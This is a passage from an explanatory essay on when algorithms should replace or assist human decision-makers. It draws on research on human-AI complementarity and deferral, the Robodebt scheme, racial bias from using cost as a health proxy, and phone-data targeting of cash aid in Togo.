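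Byun and Wilder look for a rule that is never worse than ignoring the AI, as long as the AI's quality is within limits the person accepts. Such a rule exists if the AI's estimates have a positive relationship with the truth of at least some minimum strength, and the person's and the AI's errors are not positively correlated. The person starts from their own estimate and works out the estimate the AI would usually give alongside it. They then adjust their own estimate slightly up if the AI's actual estimate is higher than expected, or slightly down if it is lower.

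Positively correlated errors make a gain harder to guarantee. The condition uses covariance, which is the correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. Suppose the covariance between the AI's estimates and the truth is at least 10, and a fifth of the variation in the person's estimates is error. To guarantee a gain, the covariance between the person's errors and the AI's must then be below 2. If only a tenth of the variation is error, the limit falls to 1, so the limit on shared error is stricter for experts than for novices. Meeting the condition guarantees only augmentation, because Byun and Wilder compare the person using the AI with the person alone.

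They also measured how much real errors overlap, using two OpenAI models from 2025. On ForecastBench, a set of questions about future events, the correlation between the models' errors and people's was 0.96. On forecasts of 43 social science experiments, it was 0.22, and prompting the models for contrarian reasoning lowered this to −0.34. The contrarian forecasts were less accurate on their own (a mean squared error of 0.035 instead of 0.029) but gave a slightly better result when combined with people's forecasts. Newer models may share more or fewer errors with people, and accuracy scores alone are not enough to tell which.

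### The no-free-lunch theorem

It might seem enough for each party to know when it is unsure. If a doctor and an AI both give well-calibrated probabilities, a hospital could average them or follow whichever is more confident. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024), in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*, prove that no such rule is safe. Their theorem assumes that

- the outcome is yes or no, and success means the share of cases classified correctly;
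- each party's probabilities are calibrated;
- a fixed rule turns the probabilities into an answer, using nothing else about the case;
- whoever writes the rule does not know how the parties' predictions and the outcomes go together.

Under these conditions, any rule that never does worse than the less accurate party must follow the same party every time, except when the other party is completely certain.

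The invented example below follows the method of their proof. A doctor and an AI assess 180 patients. The hospital averages their probabilities for each patient and answers "yes" if the average is above 50%.

| Patients | True outcome | Doctor | AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | No | 75% | 33% | 54% |
| 20 | No | 33% | 75% | 54% |
| 60 | Yes | 75% | 100% | 88% |
| 60 | Yes | 100% | 75% | 88% |
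| 10 | Yes | 100% | 33% | 67% |
| 10 | Yes | 33% | 100% | 67% |

Both parties are calibrated. For instance, the doctor gives 80 patients a 75% chance of having the condition, and 60 of them have it. Each party alone would misclassify 30 patients. Averaging their probabilities would misclassify 40, because it would classify every patient in the first two rows as having the condition.

In the same example, a hospital with records of past cases could see that a prediction of 75% from one party and 33% from the other always meant "no", and use that pattern to classify all 180 patients correctly. Complementarity is therefore still possible under the theorem, but calibration alone can't guarantee it. The hospital also needs data on how the doctor's and the AI's predictions relate to the outcomes, or a good reason to think the two are independent.

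The choice of loss also matters. Under squared error, a plain average of the two predictions is never worse than the less accurate one, which is why the average in the shelter example always did better than the caseworker's 4.

The exception for certainty supports modest teamwork, in which one party decides and the other corrects only obvious mistakes. This is close to allowing overrides only in broken-leg cases. Peng and colleagues warn that being 95% sure isn't enough, because a party that is right in 95% of such cases overall may be right much less often when the other party disagrees.

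Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, answer the theorem by letting the combination rule depend on the particular case. A doctor who sees that the AI has misread a scar as a tumour is using more than two probabilities. When the person and the AI agree, suppose the final decision follows them. It then follows from Campagner and colleagues' definitions that complementarity requires two things:

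- The final decision must keep the person's right answer against a wrong AI more often than it keeps the person's wrong answer against a right AI.
- It must adopt the AI's right answer against a wrong person more often than it adopts the AI's wrong answer against a right person.

The caseworker who made 28 good overrides and 72 bad ones failed the first test. In seven clinical case studies, Campagner and colleagues also found what they call a dominance trap, in which an AI much better than the doctors can discourage them from correcting its errors.

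### Deferral: choosing who decides

An organisation can use a deferral rule to send some cases to a person and leave the rest to the system, instead of blending their answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) traces the idea to 1957 work on classifiers that could decline to answer. Later researchers added a model of how well the person would do on the deferred cases.

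To minimise errors, the system should hand a case to a person whenever that person is at least as likely as the system to be right about it. Suppose the system's confidence in its answer is 70% in each of two cases, and caseworkers are right about 90% of cases like the first and 60% of cases like the second. The system should hand over only the first. A simpler rule that handed over every case below 80% confidence would send both to caseworkers and make an error on the second more likely.

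To learn such a rule, developers need past cases with both the expert's decision and the correct answer. The no-free-lunch theorem depends on the absence of these joint records. Collecting them takes work, and *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows* (2026) derives a minimum amount of human evaluation an organisation needs before it can safely release AI answers without review.

The records can also go out of date as people get tired. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms. They correctly cleared about 83% of healthy patients early in the morning, but only about 72% by late morning. A rule based on their average performance would send them too many cases late in the morning. Mou and colleagues' own method adjusts to the expert's recent record, and it outperformed standard deferral in tests with simulated experts. But the selective labels problem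 arises again, because the system learns whether the expert was right only on cases it passed on, and only if someone later checks the answer.

Deferral also wastes information when the AI and the expert each hold part of the answer. Pugnana and colleagues describe a task with four equally likely answers. The AI has one fact, perhaps from vital signs, that narrows the four to two, and the expert has another, perhaps from the patient's account, that narrows them to a different two. Each alone is right half the time, and passing cases between them leaves accuracy at 50%. If the expert tells the AI the missing fact, accuracy rises to 100%.

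Pugnana and colleagues propose that the system ask a human expert for information instead of a decision. If the expert has time for only 10% of cases, the system should ask about the 10% in which the answer is expected to reduce its error most. These may not be the cases where its predictions are least certain, since some of those will be just as hard to predict with the expert's help.

It is less clear how much this sharing helps in practice. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) found that the best policy in an online fact-checking task let the AI handle the cases it was confident about and gave people the rest, along with its prediction. Showing people the prediction added almost nothing to the benefit of dividing the cases. But that result concerns sharing the AI's prediction with people, while Pugnana and colleagues want people to share facts with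 the AI.

Dividing the work can also leave it unclear who is accountable for a decision. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists this as a risk of deferral, along with error rates that differ between groups of people.

### Is complementarity the right standard?

Some sympathetic critics think complementarity is a poor goal. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, point out that it measures only relative accuracy. A bad doctor and a bad AI can achieve it by being slightly more accurate together than either is alone. Accuracy can also improve on average while getting worse for one group of patients. Organisations can measure complementarity only after they learn the outcomes, so a doctor can't use it to decide whether to trust the AI about a current patient.

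Complementarity also doesn't measure the time and work needed to achieve a gain. Ferrario and colleagues imagine a forensic examiner who uses voice-recognition software to compare robbery calls with suspects' interviews. The examiner and the software usually agree, so combining their judgements improves accuracy only slightly. But each extra round of comparison takes up the examiner's time, delays other cases, and adds paperwork that must hold up under cross-examination. The lab may reasonably decide that the extra accuracy isn't worth the delay.

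Their reply is to keep complementarity but give it a smaller role. A record of joint success is evidence that a way of working is reliable, alongside evidence about training, monitoring, fairness and whether the system predicts the right thing. They also propose subtracting the cost:

net gain = reduction in loss compared with the better party alone − λ × cost of the interaction.

Here λ is the smallest improvement the organisation would accept for each unit of cost. In the shelter example with independent errors, adding the caseworker's estimate lowers the variance from 1 to 0.8. If the city wants a reduction of at least 0.02 for every minute of staff time, the caseworker's estimate is worth having only if it takes ten minutes or less. Ferrario and colleagues advise regulators not to require complementarity, because organisations would then aim for a small measurable gain and neglect everything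 else that makes a decision reliable.

Subtracting costs does not account for people's other aims. If the city scores decisions only by later shelter stays, a caseworker who houses a family near the children's school will sometimes appear to have made a mistake. Supporters can fairly object to that scoring, but they need to say beforehand which other aims count and how the city should measure them. Otherwise they could excuse any loss of accuracy by saying the caseworker was pursuing another aim.

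## The case that people still decide, through the system's design

"Replace" and "combine" both describe whether a program, a person or both decide a case once it arrives. Some scholars of public administration and computing think these words mislead, because people have settled much of the outcome by then. In the invented city, officials chose a shelter stay within 12 months as the target. An applicant who sleeps in a car all year therefore never counts as harmed, however a caseworker or a model assesses the file. On this view, automation moves discretion, the freedom to choose among several lawful decisions, from caseworkers to the designers, managers and vendors who build and run the system.

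A court could use the model in the New York bail study to reduce either missed court dates or jailing, but accurate predictions don't determine which is better. Judges make that trade-off one defendant at a time, and some are stricter than others. A court that adopted the model would make it once for all defendants, when it set the threshold.

### From the front desk to the software department

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) traces this shift in two Dutch agencies. It starts with the political scientist Michael Lipsky, who argued in 1980 that the daily choices of welfare workers, police officers and other "street-level bureaucrats" amount to public policy. Dutch student-grant officials once had this kind of power. They estimated the incomes of shopkeepers who kept poor accounts, and sometimes phoned students to ask how they were doing. They might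 give a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone with a car could pay for their own education.

The grants office began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store records and print letters. Automating one step required standardising the steps before it, so the office gradually turned its judgements into categories. By the early 1980s, officials did little more than accept or reject what the computer proposed. Under a 1986 law, the computer decided alone, and a person assessed an application only if the student objected. Bovens and Zouridis call an agency a system-level bureaucracy once nobody in it handles individual cases and its central staff are system designers.

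Speeding fines changed faster. Before 1990, a police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign had been missing. Afterwards, cameras photographed number plates and a collection agency's computer sent out fixed fines. The law no longer allowed reductions for missing signs.

Designers still had to turn each statute into decision trees, define its vague terms and choose which databases to link. The student-grant system, for example, used an interpretation of the travel-expense rules that the administrative court later rejected. A misreading built into a program affects every case where the rule applies, rather than just one caseworker's cases.

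Bovens and Zouridis confined their argument to large agencies that process thousands of routine cases, and thought it worked best where laws have an if-then form. Extending it to learned models requires a further argument. The Dutch designers wrote out their decision trees, so they could read what they had decided. Designers of a learned model choose the target, the data and the method, but a computer finds the weights, so they may not know in advance whom their choices will favour. When Allegheny County added homelessness to its housing target, women's share of the top-scoring single applicants fell. The county chose the target but less obviously chose that result. Still, it measured the change and kept the new target, so it would be hard for the county to deny responsibility for the result.

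Sometimes the designer is outside government altogether, like the vendor that chose the points in the VI-SPDAT homelessness questionnaire.

### Objections to deciding by prediction

Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan go further in *Against Predictive Optimization*, arguing that designers often shouldn't build such systems at all. Predictive optimization is their name for using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. They reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages and chose eight consequential uses to examine closely, including pretrial risk scores such as COMPAS. They raise seven objections:

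- A good prediction may not lead to a good decision. In the housing example, the people at highest risk gained least from a flat.
- The target often differs from what officials care about.
- The people in the training data often differ from those the system will judge.
- Nobody can predict many social outcomes accurately, with or without machine learning.
- Adjusting the algorithm can't fully cure differences in how well it works for different groups.
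- Giving people a real chance to contest decisions takes staff and time, which eats into the promised savings.
- People change their behaviour once they know what the system rewards.

Wang and colleagues found that their objections applied to all eight uses and that redesigning the systems would not easily overcome them. Developers justify these systems by promising accuracy, fairness and efficiency. A system that doesn't deliver them lacks legitimacy, meaning a rightful claim to decide. Wang and colleagues would therefore require developers to show that a system isn't harmful before anyone uses it.

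Several of the objections apply to people too. A judge setting bail also predicts an uncertain future from partial information, and a defendant may find a judge's hunch harder to contest than a score. The objections are more useful for deciding what developers should have to prove than for judging whether human decisions would turn out better.

*A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (Coston and Kawakami, 2022) takes a less sweeping approach. It uses validity theory, the study of whether a test measures what its users think it measures, to develop questions for a team to discuss before deciding whether to build a predictive tool.

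### Robodebt

The Australian scheme known as Robodebt sought to recover supposed overpayments from welfare recipients between July 2015 and November 2019. It used a fixed rule, not machine learning, but people chose the rule, the evidence it needed and who had to prove it wrong. Designers of learned models make the same kinds of choice.

Information Age, an Australian technology magazine, explains that recipients had to report their income every fortnight, while the tax office gave the government yearly totals. When the two differed without explanation, officials used averaging, according to Services Australia, the agency that now runs these payments. They spread a person's yearly pay evenly across the fortnights and used the result in place of the fortnightly figures that the law required.

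Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Suppose also that the benefit is A$550 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar of income above A$100. She was entitled to the full A$550 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. But averaging spreads her A$26,000 in pay over the whole year, giving her an income of A$1,000 a fortnight, which would have entitled her to only A$100. The result is a debt of 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, although she owes nothing. Averaging is reliable for people with steady pay, but many people claim benefits because their pay varies.

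Officials had used tax data to look for mismatches before Robodebt. According to a passage of the royal commission's report reproduced by Self-Employed Australia, they had already reviewed about 20,000 such files for each of the years in question and had probably found most of the overpayments. Robodebt removed the step in which an official looked for proof before claiming a debt. BTW Media, a technology news site, says the online version, introduced in 2016, left recipients to enter old pay details or get records from past employers. Some of those records dated back to the 2010–11 financial year. If recipients didn't provide the information, the system could use the average.

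The robodebt scheme raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business, a trade publication. Not everyone paid, but the government wrongly recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily (2023). The New Daily also reports that the Federal Court ruled the scheme unlawful in 2019 and that a settlement of A$1.2 billion followed in 2020. Redress was still under way in September 2026, when the government planned a law to exempt about 125,000 people's compensation from tax, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

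The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry led by the former judge Catherine Holmes, made 57 recommendations. It called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", as quoted in the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The inquiry also traced the decisions behind the rule. In early 2015 the department responsible for social security policy repeatedly warned that the plan might need new legislation. LSJ, a magazine for lawyers, reports that the proposal to Cabinet did not disclose the intended use of averaging, and that the commission found the proposal misleading.

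Supporters of replacing human judgement can fairly say that Robodebt is no evidence against their view. Meehl's formulas became respected because they accurately predicted what later happened to people, and the averaging rule would have failed that test. But Robodebt also counts against the view that having a person in the process is enough. Its first version was manual, and later versions increased staff involvement again, yet averaging continued until November 2019.

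### Who answers for a refusal

If an agency refuses an applicant a benefit or a home, someone should be able to explain why, defend the reasons and change the decision if the reasons turn out to be bad. A program can list the facts that lowered the applicant's score, but it can't justify treating those facts as grounds for refusal, and nobody can discipline it or vote it out. A caseworker who only passes on the score can't justify the refusal either. The people who chose the target and the rules could, but an applicant rarely knows who they are.

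Ordinary appeals don't close this gap, because they are good at catching rules that officials have applied wrongly, but the designers' power lies in writing the rules. In Australia, tribunal members rejected income averaging in numerous individual cases while the scheme continued, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. A successful appeal could cancel one person's debt, but the next person would still have to bring their own.

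Bovens and Zouridis therefore wanted parliament to review how an agency had translated a new law into software before the agency used the software. They proposed publishing the decision trees online, so that citizens could check their own cases and interest groups could challenge the rules in court. For people whose circumstances the designers hadn't foreseen, they suggested hardship clauses and a guarantee that staff would assess anyone's case on request. They accepted that a large welfare state can no longer give a full justification in every case.

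Legal duties of human oversight are only a partial remedy, since an overseer may have no say over the system's target. Holding designers to account is also slow. The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people referred to it by the royal commission, but its report, *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), appeared more than six years after Robodebt ended. Australia has meanwhile returned to automated enforcement elsewhere in its welfare system. Brookes (2026), in *‘Flawed and dangerous’ welfare compliance reboot*, reports that in October the employment department was about to resume some of its most severe automated penalties. The department had begun suspending them more than two years earlier because of IT errors and failures to follow social security policy. Advocates objected that the government had not shown how it had dealt with the unlawful decisions.

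### What patients accept

Americans' willingness to accept AI in healthcare depends heavily on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare, but Want Humans Making Final Calls* (Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults in June 2026. A news summary, *Americans want human oversight of AI in health care, Pew survey finds* (2026), gives the figures. In the survey, 78% were open to AI translating health information, including 26% who would accept it without human review. For insurance decisions, only 5% would let AI decide alone, and 46% wanted no AI involved. Among people with higher incomes, 43% were comfortable with AI in their own diagnosis and treatment, compared with 22% of those with lower incomes, who are also more likely to depend on public benefits.

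Healthcare Dive's *Patients want a human in the loop for AI healthcare tools* (2026) concludes that patients are uncomfortable with AI judging claims even when a person is involved. That is a little strong, since only 46% ruled it out. A Gallup poll found more acceptance of AI in treatment. *Patient comfort with AI's clinical decisions tied to provider oversight* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that over half of US adults would be comfortable with AI making decisions about diagnosis and treatment, but only if a clinician could review and override them. The Pew survey asked about a provider relying on AI, and 60% were uncomfortable. The wording probably explains much of the difference.

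*Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports Pew research showing that people also want to know when their care involves AI. Health Policy Institute of Ohio's *Polls* (2026) cites a national survey by Ohio State University's medical center in which 42% were open to AI as part of their care, down from 52% in 2024, so acceptance is not simply growing with familiarity.

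These results support the demand that someone be accountable for a decision, but they can't show that a given system's power is legitimate. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) criticises writers on automated decisions for confusing legitimacy with public acceptance. The headline questions also concern who checks the AI's output. A patient could get the clinician's review they requested and still have no influence over how the insurer's system defines necessary care.

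### The reply: software can be tested

Defenders of algorithms can accept that people decide through design and draw the opposite conclusion. Human decisions also rest on choices nobody has examined, as the Dutch student with the car found out. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and Cass Sunstein make this case in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018). They distinguish the program that scores people from the process of building it, in which people choose the outcome, inputs and training data. Each of those choices can introduce discrimination but can also leave a record, whereas a manager who rejects a job applicant may hide the real reason or not know it.

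An investigator can change one fact in a file, rerun the program and see whether the score changes, whereas a caseworker can't judge the same family afresh with only its race changed. An investigator can also retrain a model on a different target and count who gains and who loses. Researchers did this to show the effect of using cost as a stand-in for need in a widely used health-care program. If the agency corrects the design, every later case benefits, but retraining hundreds of caseworkers may not change what they do.

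Bovens and Zouridis cite some support for this from Dutch agencies, where decisions were of much better legal quality when software supported them fully. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of the decision and officials relied on it too heavily. Bovens and Zouridis suggest that a partly automated office may do worse than one that relies on human discretion or one that is fully automated.

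The argument depends on someone having access to the system and a reason to examine it. Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein therefore want rules that make organisations keep the records an investigator would need. The vendor of COMPAS keeps secret how the program weights and combines the facts about a defendant, so defendants benefit little from a program being easier to test than a judge.

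Robodebt's rule was simple enough to test with a spreadsheet. The department could have taken a few hundred files its staff had already investigated, calculated the debts by averaging and compared them with the debts payslips supported. Ministers could have asked for that comparison before approving the scheme, but the proposal they received contained no mention of the averaging.

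## What a system can learn from records that people made

Robodebt's designers could have checked their rule against payslips. Designers of learned models rarely have anything as reliable, and they usually test a model on more records of the kind they trained it on. If those records are all wrong in the same way, the model can pass the test and still be wrong about what the agency wants to know.

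A system may predict outcomes better than the people whose records it learned from. The New York bail model used only court files, yet it seems to have identified risky defendants better than the judges did. Clerks' random errors tend to cancel out over thousands of cases, but more data can't remove an error that skews the records of a whole group of people in the same direction. A scoring tool that American hospitals used for millions of patients had this kind of error.

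### Health costs as a proxy for illness

US health systems run care programs that give patients with complex needs dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so health systems use commercial software to decide which patients to offer them to. By industry estimates, software of this type scores about 200 million people a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one typical product at a large academic hospital, using the records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients from 2013 to 2015. The researchers had the software's inputs, its scores and the target it was trained to predict, which outsiders seldom see for commercial products.

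The software used a year of insurance claims, excluding race, to predict each patient's total medical costs in the following year. The hospital automatically put forward for the care program patients whose scores were in the top 3%. It referred the rest of the top 45% to their own doctors, who considered whether the program would help.

The score predicted costs about equally well for both groups. Black patients with a median score went on to cost $5,147 on average, and White patients $4,995. But the score badly understated how ill Black patients were relative to White patients. At the cut-off for automatic selection, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Blood tests and blood pressure readings also showed that Black patients had more severe diabetes, hypertension, kidney failure and anaemia than White patients with the same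 score.

The two results are consistent because hospitals and insurers spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Black patients cost $1,801 less a year on average than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers to care, such as transport, childcare, time off work and distrust of doctors. They cite a trial in which Black patients randomly assigned to a Black doctor accepted more preventive care than those assigned to a White doctor.

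The researchers then estimated how many people the error had kept out. In a simulation, they replaced the healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it, until the Black and White patients at the cut-off were equally ill. The share of automatically selected patients who were Black rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

### How equal illness produces unequal scores

In an invented example of the mechanism, a hospital has 40 patients with good access to care and 40 with poor access. In each group, ten people have three chronic conditions, ten have four, ten have five and ten have six. Treating one condition fully costs $3,000 a year. Patients with good access get all the care they need, and the others get three-quarters of what they need.

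| Chronic conditions | Yearly cost with good access | Yearly cost with poor access |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | $9,000 | $6,750 |
| 4 | $12,000 | $9,000 |
| 5 | $15,000 | $11,250 |
| 6 | $18,000 | $13,500 |

Suppose a model predicts all these costs exactly, and the hospital gives 40 places to the patients with the highest predictions. Patients with good access get 30 places and those with poor access get 10, although the two groups are equally ill. Patients with poor access need six conditions to get a place, compared with four for patients with good access. If the hospital ranked patients by illness instead, each group would get 20 places.

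In symbols, cost = $3,000 × a × n, where n is the number of conditions and a is the share of needed care the patient receives. Two patients with the same score have the same value of a × n, so a patient with a = 0.75 has a third more conditions than one with a = 1.

The model in this example predicts cost without error, so a larger sample or a better algorithm would not change its rankings. Giving a real model data on which patients struggle to reach a clinic could even make its rankings worse, because it could predict those patients' low costs more accurately and would then rank them even lower.

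### What a new target changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models in the same way, each on a different target. They then looked at the 3% of patients each model scored highest.

| Target | Share of all patients' costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
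| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

All three models identified both expensive patients and ill ones reasonably well, so a developer looking only at overall accuracy could have defended any of them. But changing the target nearly doubled Black patients' share of the top group.

The manufacturer repeated the main analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and counted 48,772 more active chronic conditions among Black patients than among White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer replaced future cost with an index of predicted health and cost, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. They kept the same patients, inputs and training method. The old records therefore contained much of the information the software needed, and the main fault was the designers' choice of what it should predict.

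Doctors' reviews of patients made little difference to the share of Black patients in the program. Of the patients who joined, 19.2% were Black. Picking at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, and the difference was not statistically significant in the paper's test. Picking the patients at each score who were predicted to have the most chronic conditions would have given 26.9%. Practice location and other eligibility rules also affected who joined, so the doctors weren't responsible for the whole shortfall.

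*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that conventional validity checks would have approved the software in this case, because cost is a reliable and well-measured record of how much care people use. That seems right for a check of the scores against later bills, but comparing the scores with blood tests is also a validity check, and the software failed it.

The 84% figure relies on recorded diagnoses, and a chronic condition enters the records only after a doctor finds it. Black patients in the hospital study were sicker than White patients but made fewer outpatient visits (4.3 a year compared with 4.9), so the new target probably still misses some illness among people who seldom see a doctor.

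### Cash aid in Togo

The hospital already had records of illness when its supplier chose to predict cost. Togo's government had almost no data for identifying poor people when it wanted to send them emergency cash during the pandemic. It had no register of household incomes, and its last census, in 2011, had not recorded wealth. Its scheme, Novissi, began in April 2020 by paying informal workers around the capital, whom officials identified from the voter roll. Later that year the government wanted to reach the poorest people in the 100 poorest cantons, Togo's smallest administrative areas. It had enough money for 29% of those who registered there.

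Aiken, Bellue and colleagues (2022), in *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, describe how they helped to choose the recipients from phone records. These records show when, where and for how long people call, but they don't show who is poor. The researchers got that information from household surveys, in several steps:

1. In 2018 and 2019, government interviewers visited 6,171 households for about three hours each and asked about spending on more than 200 items.
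2. The researchers found the 12 facts about a household, such as its possessions, that best predicted its spending. They combined these into a proxy means test, a formula that estimates living standards from a short questionnaire.
3. In September 2020, interviewers phoned people in the areas due for aid and put the questionnaire to 8,915 of them.
4. A model learned which patterns in these people's phone records went with low estimated spending, and then scored everyone else on the network.

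The researchers also tried using phone records without survey answers, assuming that the people who spent least on calls and texts were the poorest. The methods differed greatly in the share of the poorest 29% of phone users they would have missed, as the table shows for both the rural scheme and a simulated national one.

| Way of choosing recipients | Missed in the rural scheme | Missed in a national scheme |
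|---|---|---|
| At random | 70% | 71% |
| Informal workers first | 78% | 76% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 68% | 60% |
| Poorest cantons first | 67% | 52% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) first | 61% | 55% |
| Farm workers first | 59% | 48% |
| Model trained on phone records and survey answers | 53% | 50% |
| Proxy means test for every household | no data | 37% |

In the rural scheme, the untrained phone rule was barely better than chance, while the trained model beat every alternative available at the time but still missed more than half of the poorest people. In the national simulation, paying farm workers first did slightly better than the trained model. A questionnaire for every household would have been much better than either, but Togo had no time to carry one out.

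The rural figures are also less certain than they look. The phone survey couldn't measure spending in full, so the researchers counted people as poor if the proxy means test rated them poor. That formula explains only about 48% of the variation in household spending, and the 53% error rate therefore compares one estimate of poverty with another.

### People outside the data

The model could score only people who used a phone. In the 2018–2019 survey, 71% of rural men and 33% of rural women owned one. Households that gave interviewers no phone number lived on about $1.75 per adult a day, compared with $2.56 for households that gave one, so the people missing from the data were poorer than those in it.

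Among phone users, the model was no more likely to wrongly exclude women than men. But far fewer rural women could apply, so an auditor who had only the model's error rates might wrongly conclude that the scheme treated the sexes equally. Other steps shut out people of both sexes. About 40% of eligible people tried to register, and 72% of attempts to join succeeded, after an average of four tries. Better predictions would not have helped anyone who was excluded at these earlier steps.

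Survey answers also determine what kind of poverty a phone model can find. In *Predicting Well-Being with Mobile Phone Data* (2026), Aiken, Blumenstock and colleagues compared Togo with Afghanistan, Côte d'Ivoire and Malawi. Predictions of household wealth, measured by possessions, had correlations of 0.20 to 0.59 with the survey results. The correlations were 0.04 to 0.17 for food security and close to zero for income. An agency that wants to help people who are going hungry this month might therefore get a list of people who have been poor for years.

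Most of the gain in accuracy came from the first 1,000 to 2,000 people surveyed, although accuracy was still rising slowly at about 4,500. These are small samples for a scheme that can then score millions of subscribers. *Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) found that proxy means tests were more accurate than phone models in Bangladesh and Togo, but that phone models were better value when the budget was small relative to the number of households to screen. Even so, the Bangladesh work involved detailed spending surveys and community wealth rankings of 5,000 households.

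### How fast the answers go out of date

Surveys need to be repeated because people's circumstances and phone habits change. In the Togo study, using a model or phone records about 18 months old reduced overall accuracy by 4% to 6% and the share of recipients who were actually poor by 10% to 14%. The second drop was nearly as large as the phone model's gain over choosing recipients by area.

*Time Is (Not) Money* (Barriga-Cabanillas, Korb and Lybbert, 2024) tested the same idea in Haiti with 505 people who were interviewed in 2018 and again in 2021. A model trained on the 2018 survey estimated wealth from phone company records. Its estimates had a correlation of 0.438 with people's wealth in 2018 and 0.366 with their wealth in 2021. The paper attributes the drop to changes in who was rich or poor, new phone habits, and apps such as WhatsApp, whose calls and messages don't appear in the phone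 company's records.

The paper's summary describes the old model as 15% to 30% worse than one trained on the second survey, but in the results table the new model's correlation is only 0.318, lower than the old model's. The old model may have had an advantage because researchers trained and tested it on the same people. Still, the figures suggest that phone records contained less information about wealth by 2021. If so, retraining would not have restored the lost accuracy.

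Proxy means tests also become less accurate over time. *Moving targets* (Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock, 2023) used ten years of surveys from four African countries and found that error rates started at about 42% and rose by 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. In a six-country version of the study, the yearly rise was 1.5 to 1.9 points. Outdated household data added about three times as much error as outdated formulas, so an agency that refits its formula but keeps its old household data fixes the smaller problem. Governments typically update every five to eight years, while the study recommends every one to three.

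Poverty is even harder to estimate after a sudden shock. Researchers reported on the World Bank's data blog that when a crisis cuts people's spending, the usual inputs (housing, education, possessions) stay almost the same, so a model predicts little change in poverty. More sophisticated algorithms failed in the same way.

### Models that need fewer labelled examples

All the models discussed so far learned from labelled examples, which are past cases with known outcomes. General-purpose language models can work without such examples, which may weaken the argument that people must supply the answers.

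In *MedJev*, Lee, Sha and colleagues (2026) tested a small model that is built on a general-purpose one, runs on a laptop and needs no past cases with known outcomes. Using data from patients' first 24 hours in hospital, it ranked their risk of dying there with an AUC of 0.926, compared with 0.902 for a conventional model trained on the hospital's own outcomes. But the conventional model did better at predicting at triage which emergency patients the hospital would admit, scoring 0.809 to the small model's 0.745.

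One plausible reason is that textbooks describe which patients are likely to die, whereas admission also depends on a hospital's available beds and usual practices. The developers had also adapted the new model to local data, using clinical notes from the same hospital database as the test patients.

Its estimates of the risk of death were also poor, off by an average of about 29 percentage points, because the model lacked information on how common death was among these patients. With 50 to 200 labelled cases, the researchers cut that error to less than one point. The model thus needed far fewer labels from people, though a hospital that acts on its probabilities would still need some.

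Results on clinical notes are mixed. Dalmia (2026), in *Systematic Evaluation of Large Language Models for Post-Discharge Clinical Action Extraction*, found that language models without special training matched or beat purpose-trained models at identifying whether a discharge note called for action, but were worse at sorting the actions into detailed categories. *Bridging the Domain Divide* (2026) found that purpose-trained models did best on the kind of notes they were trained on and struggled with obstetrics notes, where language models did relatively better. Language models therefore have an advantage when an agency has a new task and no labelled cases.

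The worst result for language models comes from *Reliable Multilingual Orthopedic Decision Support from Clinical Narratives* (2026), which tested three of them on sorting notes in English, Hindi and Punjabi into six categories. None scored above 0.33 out of 1 in any language, far below models trained for the task. The three included a 7-billion-parameter model much weaker than today's best, so the result is a poor guide to what current systems can do.

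A language model that reads notes still depends on what people chose to write. It can find a broken leg in a file only if somebody mentioned it. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) found that language models could help child-welfare workers find concerns buried in long case notes. But workers adjusted to a family's new needs before anyone updated the written plan, so a model that tracked progress against that plan could be using outdated goals.

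### Fewer labels still leave a target to choose

A hospital could ask a language model which patients will need the most care next year without giving it any labelled cases. "Need the most care" might mean the highest bills, the most emergency visits or the worst health, and the hospital would select different patients depending on which it chose. If it asked for predicted bills, a more accurate model would reproduce the gap in bills between equally ill patients.

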